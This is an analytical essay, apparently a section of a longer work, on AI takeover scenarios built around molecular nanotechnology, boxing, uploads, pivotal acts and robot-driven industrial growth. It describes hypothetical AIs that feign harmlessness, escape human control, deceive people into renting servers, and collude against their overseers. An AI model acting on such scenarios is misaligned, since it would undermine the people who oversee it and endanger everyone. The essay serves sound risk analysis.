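Yudkowsky did not insist on this route. He compared the AI to a hacker who combines several small weaknesses to take over a computer, and who tries another combination if one fails. He also argued that safety engineers should assume an AI will have absolute power, because an AI that would hurt people if it had such power is wrongly designed. An engineer can accept that rule, just as a bridge designer allows for heavier loads than the bridge will probably carry, but predicting that anyone will build an assembler in a week requires much more evidence.

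Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the idea part of a more general plan, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 8* divides into four phases. First, researchers build a seed AI. The AI then takes over the work of improving itself. Next, it makes a long-term plan while pretending to be harmless, and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly. The book uses Yudkowsky's mail-order proteins as an illustration, but nanotechnology is only one of the AI's options.

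Bostrom lists several "superpowers" that an AI might have, such as making money and developing new technology. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that was this much better at developing technology would almost certainly build an assembler before anyone else. But the definition leaves open whether an AI could become that good just by thinking.

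*AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, made the scenario deadlier and dropped the estimate of a week. In this version, the proteins form a simple nanofactory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria", machines that copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air. These spread on the wind, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky called this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably think of something better.

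*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with MIRI's president Nate Soares, relies on nanotechnology least. It argues that any superintelligence built with techniques close to today's would kill everyone, as a sympathetic *Book review* explains. The book illustrates this with a story about an AI called Sable, which 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* retells in a video. Sable gains money, computers and human helpers without first building an assembler, whereas the AI in the 2008 scenario used nanotechnology to act outside the computer.

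In any scenario where the AI builds nanotechnology, it has to know what to build, get people or machines to build it, learn from the results, use crude tools to make better ones, and avoid being stopped.

### Designing machines that nobody has built

The 2008 version treated protein folding as the main obstacle. DW's *Why do proteins fold?* divides the problem into three questions: what physical code links a protein's sequence to its shape, how proteins fold so fast, and whether a program can predict the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold has at least partly answered the third.

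In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and remarks that he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2. He is right that AlphaFold answered those critics. They assumed that an AI would have to calculate how every atom moved. AlphaFold avoided that calculation by learning patterns from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had already measured, which shows that a problem may have a shortcut even when it is hopeless to calculate directly.

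AlphaFold depended on data from about fifty years of laboratory work. No similar data exists for assemblers, because nobody has built one. AlphaFold is good evidence that an AI can learn more from existing experiments than people expected, but not that an AI can manage without new ones.

The scenario depends more on designing proteins than on predicting their shapes, because the AI has to start with a task and find a set of proteins that will do it together. *Artificial intelligence aided design of peptides with custom secondary structure motifs* (2026) observes that protein design has not yet improved as drastically as structure prediction. Nobody has yet designed a set of proteins that works as a programmable builder.

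AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2020, and six years later no one has built a molecular assembler. This suggests that protein folding was not the last major obstacle. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is a specialised program and he was imagining what a superintelligence could do in a week.

The AI might try to deal with the other obstacles by simulating its machines. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, is the most detailed case against relying on simulation. titotal explains that the equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for large systems, so physicists use approximations. Even then, a high-quality simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

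Simulations can also disagree. Freitas, Merkle and their collaborators spent years modelling a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. In one paper, the germanium version of the tool failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, but in a later paper's more advanced simulation, it succeeded every time. Only an experiment could show which was right. CBN's recent experiments used silicon instead of diamond, so they don't settle the question, but they do show how much the outcome depends on the surface.

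A superintelligence would presumably invent better approximations for the calculations needed to design nanotechnology. In the replies to titotal's essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* on the forum LessWrong, one reader expected even an AI as good as a talented PhD student to improve them a great deal, because it could try so many ideas. Another objected that the AI would need nanocomputers to do the calculations in the first place. This is an obstacle only if the calculations are too big for existing data centres, and nobody knows whether they are.

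### Other people's hands

Acting through people is probably the easiest part of the scenario. Companies already make DNA and proteins to order, and many people do paid work for clients they have never met. It is harder to say what an AI could achieve with the small quantities of DNA and protein it would receive.

In a discussion of his series of forum posts, *Critique of Superintelligence*, James Fodor argued that an AI could get only a little protein by post in a few days, far less than it would need to compete with the world's governments and armies. To make its own protein, the AI would need laboratories, equipment and permits, and perhaps lawyers to obtain the permits. Fodor thought it could overcome all these difficulties, but not within days.

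The first proteins could not copy themselves, so the AI would depend on mail deliveries for every new batch until it had built machines that could. A tiny quantity of those machines would be enough to start with. A microgram of material weighs as much as about 700 million of Freitas's simplest assemblers, and 40 doublings would turn a microgram into a tonne.

Even self-copying machines would be limited by their ingredients. Someone replied to Fodor that machines which doubled every 100 seconds could make a million nuclear missiles in about two hours, using uranium from the sea. But seawater contains only about three micrograms of uranium per litre, and less than one per cent of that is the isotope used in bombs, so the machines would have to process about half the volume of the Mediterranean. The machines in *AGI Ruin* avoid this problem because they use only common elements.

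### Why fast thinking is not enough

Suppose that human researchers could build an assembler with *H* years of thinking and *E* years of waiting for experiments. An AI that thought *s* times as fast would need

*H*/*s* + *E*

years. If *H* is 15, *E* is 5 and *s* is a million, the thinking takes about eight minutes, but the project still takes five years. It is only four times faster than the human one. To do better, the AI has to reduce *E*, by doing fewer experiments, doing them faster or doing more of them at once.

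The number of experiments matters less than how many have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The table shows how long different numbers of successive rounds of experiments would take if the AI spent no time thinking between them.

| Successive rounds | One hour each | One day each | Three days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 10 days | 1 month |
| 100 | 4 days | 3 months | 10 months |
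| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 2.7 years | 8 years |

If each delivery of proteins took three days, the week in the 2008 scenario would allow only two rounds, so the first machines would have to work almost immediately.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that a superintelligence would need much less evidence than people do. In theory, the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question can rule out half the possibilities, so a hundred such answers would let even a superintelligence pick out the right one from at most about 10^30. Testing whether a machine works would reveal much less if nearly all the possible designs would fail, because the answer will usually be no and will rule out very little. The AI could learn more by measuring how the machine fails, if its instruments are good enough.

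Experiments also go wrong for reasons nobody anticipated. The physicist Philip Moriarty, whose group at Nottingham was the only experimental team in Freitas and Merkle's project, told titotal that the group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images. This was partly because whenever the microscope's tip lost its shape, the researchers had to move it to a metal sample for repair and then bring it back. They gave up on diamond and switched to silicon, on which they could restore the tip much more easily. titotal thinks a theorist could easily have missed this difficulty.

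Yudkowsky's example of fast learning is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. A computer can play Go this quickly because it knows the rules exactly and needs nothing from the outside world. In titotal's view, laboratory work would be extremely slow by comparison, because people have to order parts, prepare samples and repair equipment.

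Yudkowsky partly agrees in *AGI Ruin*, where he says it would be too expensive to train an AI through a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology. He concludes that any AI that could build it must be able to apply what it has learned to very different problems, which would make the AI dangerous. Someone more sceptical might conclude from the same fact that such an AI will be hard to make.

titotal describes the AI's choice as a dilemma. If it relies on people in laboratories, it has to work at their pace. If it wants to do without them, it needs an automated laboratory, which people would first have to build, probably over several years.

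Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, replied that the right question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years with an obedient nation of human helpers. He thought they might build a specialised automated laboratory in less than a year, or in a few years at most. He gave them about a 50 per cent chance of getting some kind of very powerful nanofactory, but put the chance that it would be made of diamondoid at only 5 per cent. titotal expected even a million superintelligences to fail, and doubted that they would cooperate. Kokotajlo admitted that his number was a guess and suspected that titotal's were too.

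Kokotajlo and titotal were partly discussing different situations. Kokotajlo did not assume that the AIs would work in secret, while titotal had in mind an AI that had to hide. Kokotajlo's case for fast progress is stronger because his AIs have so many helpers, but AIs that already command a whole country don't need nanotechnology to gain physical power. His argument therefore gives little support to the original scenario, in which an AI gains that power through nanotechnology.

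### From crude tools to better ones

Each generation of machines would have to build the next, and the change from soft proteins to stiff materials looks especially difficult. titotal asks why a tool would work better when held by a wobbly biological machine than at the end of a precisely controlled microscope. A protein machine also would not by itself solve the chemical problems. In Freitas and Merkle's simulations, for example, two tools carrying carbon would fuse if they touched.

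titotal's essay was too pessimistic about one step. It described research of this kind as "fairly dead" and said that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard. A reader pointed out that at least two private companies were still working on it, and CBN has since placed hundreds of pairs on silicon. But CBN's researchers used a microscope and not protein machines, so their success doesn't help an AI whose only tools are proteins from the post.

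Yudkowsky responded in November 2023 that he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knew how to build the diamond lattice. The new term covers many more materials, which makes the claim less specific but more likely to be true. Another reader, Muireall, observed that machines without diamondoid's stiffness would probably behave more like living cells, in which parts drift, steps often fail and other machinery has to make repairs.

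This weakens the idea of a lower bound. Drexler's calculations suggest what stiff machines could do if somebody built them. They are less informative about softer machines, and they don't show how to get from proteins to either kind. If no such path exists, or if it takes decades, the finished machine is not a lower bound on what an AI could do soon.

### Keeping the work secret

A new AI might attract less attention than a new assembler. In a review of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) wrote that he would be much more shocked if somebody built an assembler the following year than if somebody built an AI with general intelligence. An assembler would require big advances in hardware, which people tend to notice, whereas a few programmers might write an AI at home.

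In the mail-order scenario, the AI would try to avoid this problem by using existing services. But it would then have to choose between speed and secrecy. Running many experiments at once would save time but require more orders and more helpers. If each helper had an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming suspicious and telling the authorities, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10 per cent with ten helpers, 63 per cent with a hundred and more than 99 per cent with five hundred.

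The AI might do better to hide only its purpose. A company that wanted nanotechnology might ask an AI to develop it, and the AI could then order experiments openly. *AGI Ruin* includes this case among its examples of a dangerous AI. The people running the experiments would have little reason to be suspicious, because their employer would have approved the work.

One reader of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* suggested that an AI nobody had noticed might accept a delay of months or even years, though it might have to hurry if a rival AI was about to replace it. The long experiments would leave time to intervene, and titotal thought people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project "if we bother to look".

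### Routes nobody has thought of

Defenders of the scenario reply to all these objections that a superintelligence would not have to follow a human plan. Kokotajlo pointed out that people in the nineteenth century could not have explained how to build most of the inventions of the twentieth, but could have predicted some of them, such as aeroplanes. This is a good reason to think that other routes may exist, but a weaker reason to expect a fast one. Goertzel complained that Bostrom's book repeatedly moves from "possible" to "quite likely" without much argument, and it is easy to make the same mistake here.

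Existing programs sometimes find solutions that surprise their makers. *Nick Bostrom*, an archived encyclopedia article, mentions Bostrom's point that some programs have found working hardware designs that looked as if they should fail. In his best-known example, researchers used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, and it produced a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. But the program found this design by testing one circuit after another on real hardware. This was quick because each test was short, which may not be true of tests on molecular machines.

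Readers of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* also argued about how much it matters if Yudkowsky's favourite example fails. One compared him to a passenger who predicts a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows her the boilers are sound, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She could still be right, but the other passengers should trust her prediction a little less. Another reader replied that the passenger was really predicting sabotage, and that blowing up the boilers was only one thing a saboteur might do.

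Both have a point, and which matters more depends on whether the routes are independent. Suppose an AI has ten independent routes to power, each with a 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 89 per cent. Ruling out one route lowers it only to 87 per cent, and ruling out five lowers it to 67 per cent. But the routes may not be independent. If nanotechnology is slow to develop because experiments take time, any other route that depends on inventing a new physical technology may be slow for the same reason.

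Critics suspect that nothing could count against an appeal to unknown routes. 80,000 Hours lists "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among the critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Without some limit, the same appeal would justify fear of invisible aliens, who might also have methods that nobody has imagined.

Before anyone builds a superintelligence, researchers can test the claim that an AI could invent new physical technology within days. They could record how many rounds of experiments AI systems need to make new kinds of molecular device, especially where there is little earlier data. If the number falls steadily towards one as the systems improve, a fast route to nanotechnology will become more plausible, even if nobody can say what it is. If much better systems still need nearly as many rounds as people do, this will count against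 every fast route that involves inventing something new and physical, but not against slow routes or an AI that uses only existing technology.

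## Could nanotechnology help people contain or compete with advanced AI?

Molecular nanotechnology could give people powerful tools against a dangerous AI, but they would need to have it before that AI existed or have another AI they trusted to build it. Writers have proposed using it to build defences, to run human minds fast enough to keep up with AI, and to stop anyone from building an unsafe AI. They have also debated whether isolating an AI would still work.

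### Keeping an AI in a box

An obvious precaution with an untrusted AI is to run it on computers with no connection to the outside world and let only a few people read its answers. This limits what the AI can do directly. It also helps that carrying out a harmful plan in the outside world takes time. If the AI persuaded one of those people to start one, that person would need suppliers, factories, staff and probably months of work, and somebody might notice.

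Nanofactories would remove most of this second protection. One machine could make almost anything, including more machines like itself, so a single mistake about what to build could grow very large before anyone understood it. A microgram of machinery that doubled every hour would pass a tonne in less than two days. If it doubled once a month, it would take more than three years, which would give people plenty of time to react. Isolation therefore keeps much more of its value if molecular machines copy themselves slowly.

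Nanocomputers might also let a dangerous AI run without a data centre that a government could find. At the storage density of Drexler's mechanical design, a trillion bytes would fit into a cube about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, though the processors would need more space and power.

Physical isolation could still help. People could deny the AI access to nanofactories and build its designs only inside sealed laboratories. This would guard against accidents and theft, and give people time to study each design. But the AI's owner wants to benefit from its designs, and a medicine, for example, has to leave the laboratory to be useful. Once people start making it outside, isolation no longer protects them, and their safety depends on how well they understand the design.

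Isolating one AI also does nothing about the others. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) describes the picture of one AI in a box with humanity outside as an idealisation. People can train and run AI software as many times as they like for different purposes, so he expects far more AI capability to exist outside any box than inside it. This is a problem for anyone relying on the box, but Drexler thinks it is also partly an advantage, because people could use the AI systems outside to help manage the one inside.

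### Does any defence work against a superintelligence?

Drexler had held a version of this idea since 1986, when he claimed in *Engines of Creation* that people could use AI systems to check other AI systems. People would not have to outthink a superintelligence themselves, because equally capable systems would look for flaws in its plans. In case the checks failed, people could also use replicators to build defences in advance, in quantities that only self-copying machines could produce.

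In about 1990, Drexler discussed the first half of the idea with Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer who had chaired his doctoral committee. Drexler (2025) recalls in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that Minsky urged him to publish it. Drexler did so more than 25 years later.

The Extropians were mostly less hopeful. Den Otter thought people could hope to escape nanotechnology but not a superintelligence. In July 1999, den Otter argued that if nanotechnology was advanced enough to destroy the world, people could also use it to reach space and live there until they had uploaded themselves. In August, den Otter suggested cruder defences, such as a barrier of molten rock, or a bunker in a remote part of Australia where the owner could hold out until a spaceship was ready.

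Yudkowsky agreed about superintelligence, but he also expected shields to fail against military replicators. He therefore compared the difference between the two threats to the difference between being nuked and being shot.

Both of them imagined people facing a superintelligence with human-designed defences, whereas Drexler assumes that the defenders also have superintelligent help. *Reframing Superintelligence* separates "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, from Bostrom's "superpowers", which must also exceed what the rest of civilisation can do. Any new superintelligence would have supercapabilities, but it would have superpowers only if nobody else had prepared. Den Otter called intelligence the ultimate weapon, but defenders could have it too, along with much more machinery and a head start.

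Some defences do not depend on the attacker being less intelligent. Drexler points to an existing operating system with mathematical proofs of its security. A superintelligence cannot find a flaw that a correct proof rules out, but it could look for flaws in whatever the proof doesn't cover, such as the hardware or the people who run the system. Nobody has a comparable proof for a physical defence covering the whole world, and an attacker needs only one gap. Drexler's reasoning is enough to reject the claim that no defence could ever work, but he has not shown that defenders would win.

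### Uploads as rivals to AI

People might also try to keep up with AI by becoming more capable themselves, for example through uploading. One big attraction of uploading is that an upload would start with the goals of the person it copied, whereas nobody knows how to give a machine reliably good goals.

Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario of uploads running on nanocomputers shows how much speed could matter. The leading team has a one-day head start, and its uploads begin at 10,000 times human speed. After an hour, they find a way to run ten times faster, and an hour later they do so again.

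| Period | Speed compared with a human | Thinking time for each upload |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 10,000 times | 1.1 years |
| Second hour | 100,000 times | 11 years |
| Remaining 22 hours | 1,000,000 times | 2,500 years |

By the time the rivals' uploads start work, each of the leader's uploads will have had about 2,500 years to think. Even without the two improvements, each would have had 27 years. Yudkowsky guessed that the hardware would be modest, perhaps a cubic metre of nanocomputers drawing a megawatt of electricity, about what several hundred homes use.

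A much smaller lead could also become decisive. Suppose every competitor already has uploads running at 10,000 times human speed, and one of them finds a change that makes its uploads 50 per cent faster, 50 minutes before the others find it. In that time, the rivals' uploads have about 11 months to think and the leader's have about 17. Yudkowsky imagined the leader using the extra time to find two more improvements of the same size, which would make its uploads 2.25 times as fast as its rivals' even after the rivals had made the first change.

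This advantage could keep growing. If each further pair of improvements also took 17 months of thought, the second pair would take 22 minutes and the third 10, and the leader would reach the physical limit within about an hour and a half of its first discovery. Its rivals would still be working on their first pair. In practice, improvements would probably become harder to find, which would slow the leader and help the others catch up.

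One reader of the scenario objected that if there is an upper limit, a half-hour lead just means reaching it half an hour sooner. That is true, but the leader could do a lot of damage in half an hour at maximum speed, for example by breaking into its rivals' computers. Another reader asked whether faster uploads would get results sooner from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. They would not, because thinking faster doesn't make the collider run faster. Uploads could probably improve their own software with few outside experiments, but new weapons would need testing. A lead in thinking would therefore produce a military lead more slowly than the table suggests.

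The main weakness of uploads as competitors is that an AI could use the same nanocomputers. It would probably use them more efficiently because it would not have to imitate a brain. Its developers also would not need to scan anyone first. Yudkowsky expected such an AI to come first and called the upload scenario a wrong turn.

### Whose side would the uploads be on?

If uploads did outpace AI, ordinary people would depend on them. In March 1999, Yudkowsky thought this would be fine, because people whose selves survived uploading would surely not kill their fellow humans. That July, he argued that if the first uploads were charitable, waiting for the second wave would be much safer, since the process might not work and the first volunteers would be taking a nearly suicidal risk.

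Den Otter didn't want to rely on anyone's charity. He proposed that everyone in the project upload at the same moment so that nobody could get ahead. This might protect participants from one another, but it would do little for anyone outside. He thought simultaneous uploading was feasible only for a limited number of people, some of whom might later choose to help everyone else, and he advised anyone who wanted to be in the first wave to get rich. He also suggested trying the process first on people who did not understand what uploading could give them, and altering test copies so that they had no free will.

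Max More offered a more encouraging reason to expect good behaviour, arguing that even extremely powerful and intelligent beings would gain from cooperation and exchange. Den Otter replied that a mind able to expand and modify itself at will would not need peers. More's argument works best among uploads of similar ability, since it is less clear what ordinary people could offer them. To an upload running at 10,000 times human speed, a person who took a minute to answer a question would seem to take a week.

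By the following year, Yudkowsky no longer thought a human origin made much difference. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), he describes humans and AIs as part of a continuum of possible minds. He argues that if people could trust a human upload with some job, they could also build an AI that would do it the same way. His proposed guardian AI, the Sysop, would let den Otter upload and upgrade himself but would always be more intelligent than him.

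He was right that being born human guarantees nothing. But people know far more about how humans behave than about how a newly built AI will, and they could choose volunteers with long records of decency. This knowledge would help predict an upload's behaviour on its first day, but would be a poor guide after it had spent centuries changing its own mind. Den Otter's plans for his test copies also suggest that who owned the computers might matter more than the character of the people copied.

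### One AI with one job

In a fourth proposal, the developers of a limited AI would have it design nanotechnology, then use that technology once to stop anyone else from building an unsafe AI. Writers on AI risk call such a step a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky defended a version of the idea in an online exchange with Drexler in 2022. He wanted an AI that would think only about nanotechnology and the single use its owners had for it, and not about AI design, its programmers or any other minds. Designing a molecular bearing requires physics and chemistry, so an AI might become very good at it without learning anything about how to deceive people. Yudkowsky said the intended use would be simpler than taking apart every graphics chip that might run AI, but he chose not to name it. He thought this approach gave humanity a better chance of survival than the alternatives, though still not a good one.

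Another participant asked how Yudkowsky knew that the necessary machines could be designed without thinking about minds. The answer depends on the task. Making a strong material requires no knowledge of people, but finding every AI project in the world probably does, because some of the people running them would hide. Since Yudkowsky did not name the task, nobody else could judge whether it was as simple as he believed.

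The plan would also have to work quickly. Yudkowsky asked what a weak AI could do that would save the world from stronger ones arriving six months later. Six months allows about 180 successive rounds of experiments if each takes a day, or 60 if each takes three. People would then need to make the machines in quantity. One critic thought Yudkowsky consistently overlooked the many intermediate steps and the large amount of labour, probably by robots, that the work would require.

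Drexler's 2019 report argues that it would be hard to take control of the world, openly or by stealth, without provoking powerful states to strike first. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he points out that any plan to take over the world includes overthrowing the government of China. The plan would have to succeed at the first attempt, against surveillance and AI whose abilities the attacker did not know. Disabling AI projects is a smaller aim than ruling the world, but a government whose data centres stopped working might not be able to tell which the attacker intended. The developers would also gain only a delay unless their machines kept everyone else from starting again.

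### Many AI systems with small jobs

Drexler thinks people can get the benefits of superintelligence without building a single superintelligent agent. He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a particular task with limited time and resources. His usual example is a superintelligent translator. It might draw on a deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would still only translate text, so it would have no reason to make plans for the world.

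One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general AI could do. For a large project, some systems would propose plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose. Drexler argues that leaders would want to keep the big decisions, and that competition gives them little reason to hand them to AI. People usually have time to make strategic decisions themselves, and a system clever enough to make an excellent choice could instead offer them several excellent options.

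The plan fails if the systems secretly work together against the people using them. Drexler argues that this becomes harder when there are many systems with different knowledge and jobs, and when a single one could expose the rest. Much depends on how different the systems are. If a plot needs the silence of 20 systems, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving it away, the chance that at least one does so is 64 per cent. If all 20 reason alike and would make the same choice, the chance is only 5 per cent.

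Yudkowsky replied in the 2022 exchange that if 20 entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, people should not expect to trick them into doing otherwise. He argued that even without similar goals, the entities could get rid of human control first and divide the gains afterwards, as long as their goals were not direct opposites. Drexler answered that his case required only some workable arrangement in which AI systems could not collude, not that every group of them be safe. He said his opponents had to show that no such arrangement existed.

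Drexler is right on the logic, and Yudkowsky conceded that some set of 20 superintelligences would fail to cooperate. But he doubted that developers could find such a set with current training methods before it was too late. He found it more plausible that they could keep weaker systems from cooperating, but asked what anyone could do with weak systems that would matter. Drexler answered that people could use them to build defences.

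*Reframing Superintelligence* outlines how this might work:

1. Competing AI systems invent attacks and defences in simulations. To be cautious, the simulations assume that attackers have better technology than they are likely to have, but give the defenders far more equipment.
2. People build the defences that win, well before anyone needs them.
3. Monitoring keeps track of physical resources, to put an upper limit on what any untrusted person, state or AI could do.
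4. Security forces act before a threat exceeds that limit.

The defenders would move first and could collect enormous resources before an enemy existed. Drexler told Yudkowsky that a pivotal act meant flipping the table, whereas he wanted to reinforce it and bolt it to the floor. Any plans that dangerous AI systems made would then have limited effect.

He says little about molecular nanotechnology here, apparently because the subject had become unfashionable. In his 2018 talk, he said that people used to be able to discuss advanced nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that it was now the other way round. He did expect AI to bring "physics-limited production technology", which seems to mean manufacturing as good as the laws of nature allow. Such production could supply the defences. It could also make agreement easier, because powerful groups would have less reason to fight if there were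 enough wealth to make them all much richer. He imagined billionaires competing to build starships while today's rural poor in Africa took family trips into orbit.

Wealth would not settle every quarrel between states, because they also want to be safe from one another, and an advantage for one endangers others. Drexler hopes that defences that can't be used for attack would solve this problem. Somebody would still have to run the monitoring and decide when to step in, the same difficulty that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology met with its central controller. Drexler accepts that his sketch leaves deep questions about law and government unanswered.

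In his 2019 report, he warns that the services could empower malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build. In 2023, he acknowledged that language models had brought general-purpose agents closer than he had expected, and that developers would probably build such agents even though services made them less valuable.

### A defence that arrives in time

All these proposals require somebody to build the defences, the nanocomputers for the uploads or the machines for the pivotal act before a dangerous AI appears. Superhuman AI is likely to arrive long before the assembler, so people are very unlikely to manage this without AI's help.

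An AI capable of helping people develop nanotechnology might itself be dangerous, as Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin*. His own proposal for an AI that thinks only about nanotechnology is hard to reconcile with that argument, which may be why he rated its chances so low. If developers could make an AI this capable and completely trustworthy, they would already have solved most of the technical problem of making AI safe, and would need nanotechnology mainly to protect against other people's AI.

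Drexler's proposal is the most promising because it does not require anyone to trust a single AI. However, once AI services can design the defences, there must be enough time to build them before the first dangerous agent appears. Suppose the defences take three years to design, test and build, but a careless company could turn the same services into a dangerous agent in one year. The defences would arrive two years too late unless governments could restrain the company until then with existing laws, inspectors and treaties.

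## Does an AI need nanotechnology to gain decisive power?

An AI probably doesn't need molecular nanotechnology to gain decisive power. It could use money, computers, ordinary robots and human helpers instead. If molecular assemblers proved impossible, a takeover within days would become much less plausible, but one that took several years would not. People would have more time to notice a slower takeover, although they might not recognise it as one.

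### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs no smarter than people could overpower humanity if enough of them worked together. He leaves aside why they would want to.

His calculation starts from the fact that creating an AI takes far more computing than running it. He supposes that developers need 10^30 operations to train the first AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, and that the finished AI needs 10^14 operations a second. With the computing used in training, the developers could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years) or 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and use it to rent computers for more copies.

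The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even 30 million copies would outnumber the US armed forces by more than ten to one.

People could try to switch off the computers, so Karnofsky expects the AIs to find a safe place to run before showing any hostility. They might use payment, deception or threats to get people to buy property and rent servers for them, or use a company's own servers while appearing to do its work. They could then recruit more helpers, develop weapons, break into other computers and have robots built. The only link to nanotechnology is a footnote that refers readers to another writer's account of the older argument about superintelligence.

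Karnofsky assumes that the AIs cooperate against people, so spreading AIs among many companies and governments would not help much. Drexler's hope that AI systems would expose each other's plots would be weakest in this scenario, because millions of them would be copies of the same AI.

### Robots that build robots

A large population of AIs would still need factories and power stations. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, people provide them willingly. The United States and China each let AI run special economic zones, where robots build factories that make more robots. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. The two countries then agree to replace their rival AIs with a shared one, without realising that the rival AIs have designed it to serve their own goals. In 2030 the shared AI kills most of humanity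 with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down survivors.

This is the scenario's "race" ending; in the other ending, developers slow down. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race ending the only realistic one of the two, although Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had done more than anyone to make nanotechnology part of earlier AI-risk scenarios.

The research group Forethought calls this kind of growth an industrial explosion, also the title of a 2025 report by its researchers Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. In the January 2026 Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss three phases. AI first directs human workers. Autonomous robots and factories then build more of themselves, before atomically precise manufacturing arrives in the last phase.

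Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast they could multiply. He uses US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. If robots did all the work, growth would no longer depend on the number of workers, only on how quickly machines could produce more machines. For a single industry, the fastest possible growth rate would be

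*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*)/*k*

Here *a* is the share of output that the industry uses up as materials and energy, *d* is the share that replaces worn-out machinery, and *k* is the value of the machinery needed for each dollar of yearly output. If materials and replacements take half the output and *k* is 85 cents, then *g* is 0.59 a year and the industry doubles in about 1.2 years (ln 2/*g*). Binder does the equivalent calculation for all the industries together.

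He finds that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year without any new technology beyond the AI itself. His more technical article, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, allows for the cost of robots and computers, poorer ores, more expensive energy and construction delays. If the economy reinvested everything, it would double in nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how continuously the factories ran. If people consumed part of the output, it would double in about 1.2 to 2.2 years. The article describes Davidson and Hadshar's estimate as consistent with a doubling time of about a year.

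Better technology might greatly shorten these doubling times, and Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week. Even weekly doubling is slow compared with what Drexler and others expected of assemblers.

| Machinery | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Automated economy, with some consumption | 1.2 to 2.2 years | 12 to 22 years |
| Automated economy, everything reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years | 7½ to 12 years |
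| Fast case discussed by Forethought | 1 week | 10 weeks |
| Factory from *Nanosystems* | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Replicator from *Engines of Creation* | 1,000 seconds | Under 3 hours |

The table understates the threat from robot factories, because they would not have to start from a kilogram. The world's steelworks already produce several million tonnes a day. An AI that took control of existing industry might need only a few doublings to outproduce everyone else, while the owner of a single assembler would need 89 to reach a million tonnes.

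The first few doublings would also be the slowest. Today's factories mostly make consumer goods, not robots or machine tools, and Binder expects total output to take several years to double even if a suitable AI arrived now. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. An AI that depended on this growth would have to survive, and probably keep people's trust, for most of a decade.

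### What the extra time is worth

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, argues that this delay matters. According to the post, molecular machines would let a hostile AI stay hidden until it attacked, kill everyone before they could respond, and run its own infrastructure without people. They would also take only weeks to make and would give the AI far better computers than its rivals had. Ordinary robots would offer much less, because people would see the factories going up and could attack them before they were finished, while the AI still depended on power grids and a few data centres.

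The same post also describes a takeover without nanotechnology. The AI gains control of one country through human puppets, spends about a year secretly building robots there, and then attacks the rest of the world. A year looks far too short, because the robots would have to form an economy about as large as the whole world's. If the country began with a tenth of the world's industry, its industry would have to double more than three times. By Binder's fastest estimate, that would take two and a half years, plus startup time. Hiding so much industry would also be very hard, as the post partly acknowledges.

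How much warning people would have depends on how fast the robot economy grows. Suppose the human economy was not growing, and people became alarmed when the robot economy reached a sixteenth of its size. The robot economy would catch up in four years if it doubled every year, but in four hours if it doubled every hour.

Four years is useful only if people become alarmed. In *AI 2027* the factories are no secret, and investors and governments want more of them because the AI is curing diseases and making everyone rich. Some people are suspicious of the AI, but they look more foolish with every month that passes without a disaster. Karnofsky compares the danger to a civil war, in which rebels mostly hold off attacking until they see a real chance of winning. People watching the factories could learn how powerful an AI had become, but not what it intended to do with them.

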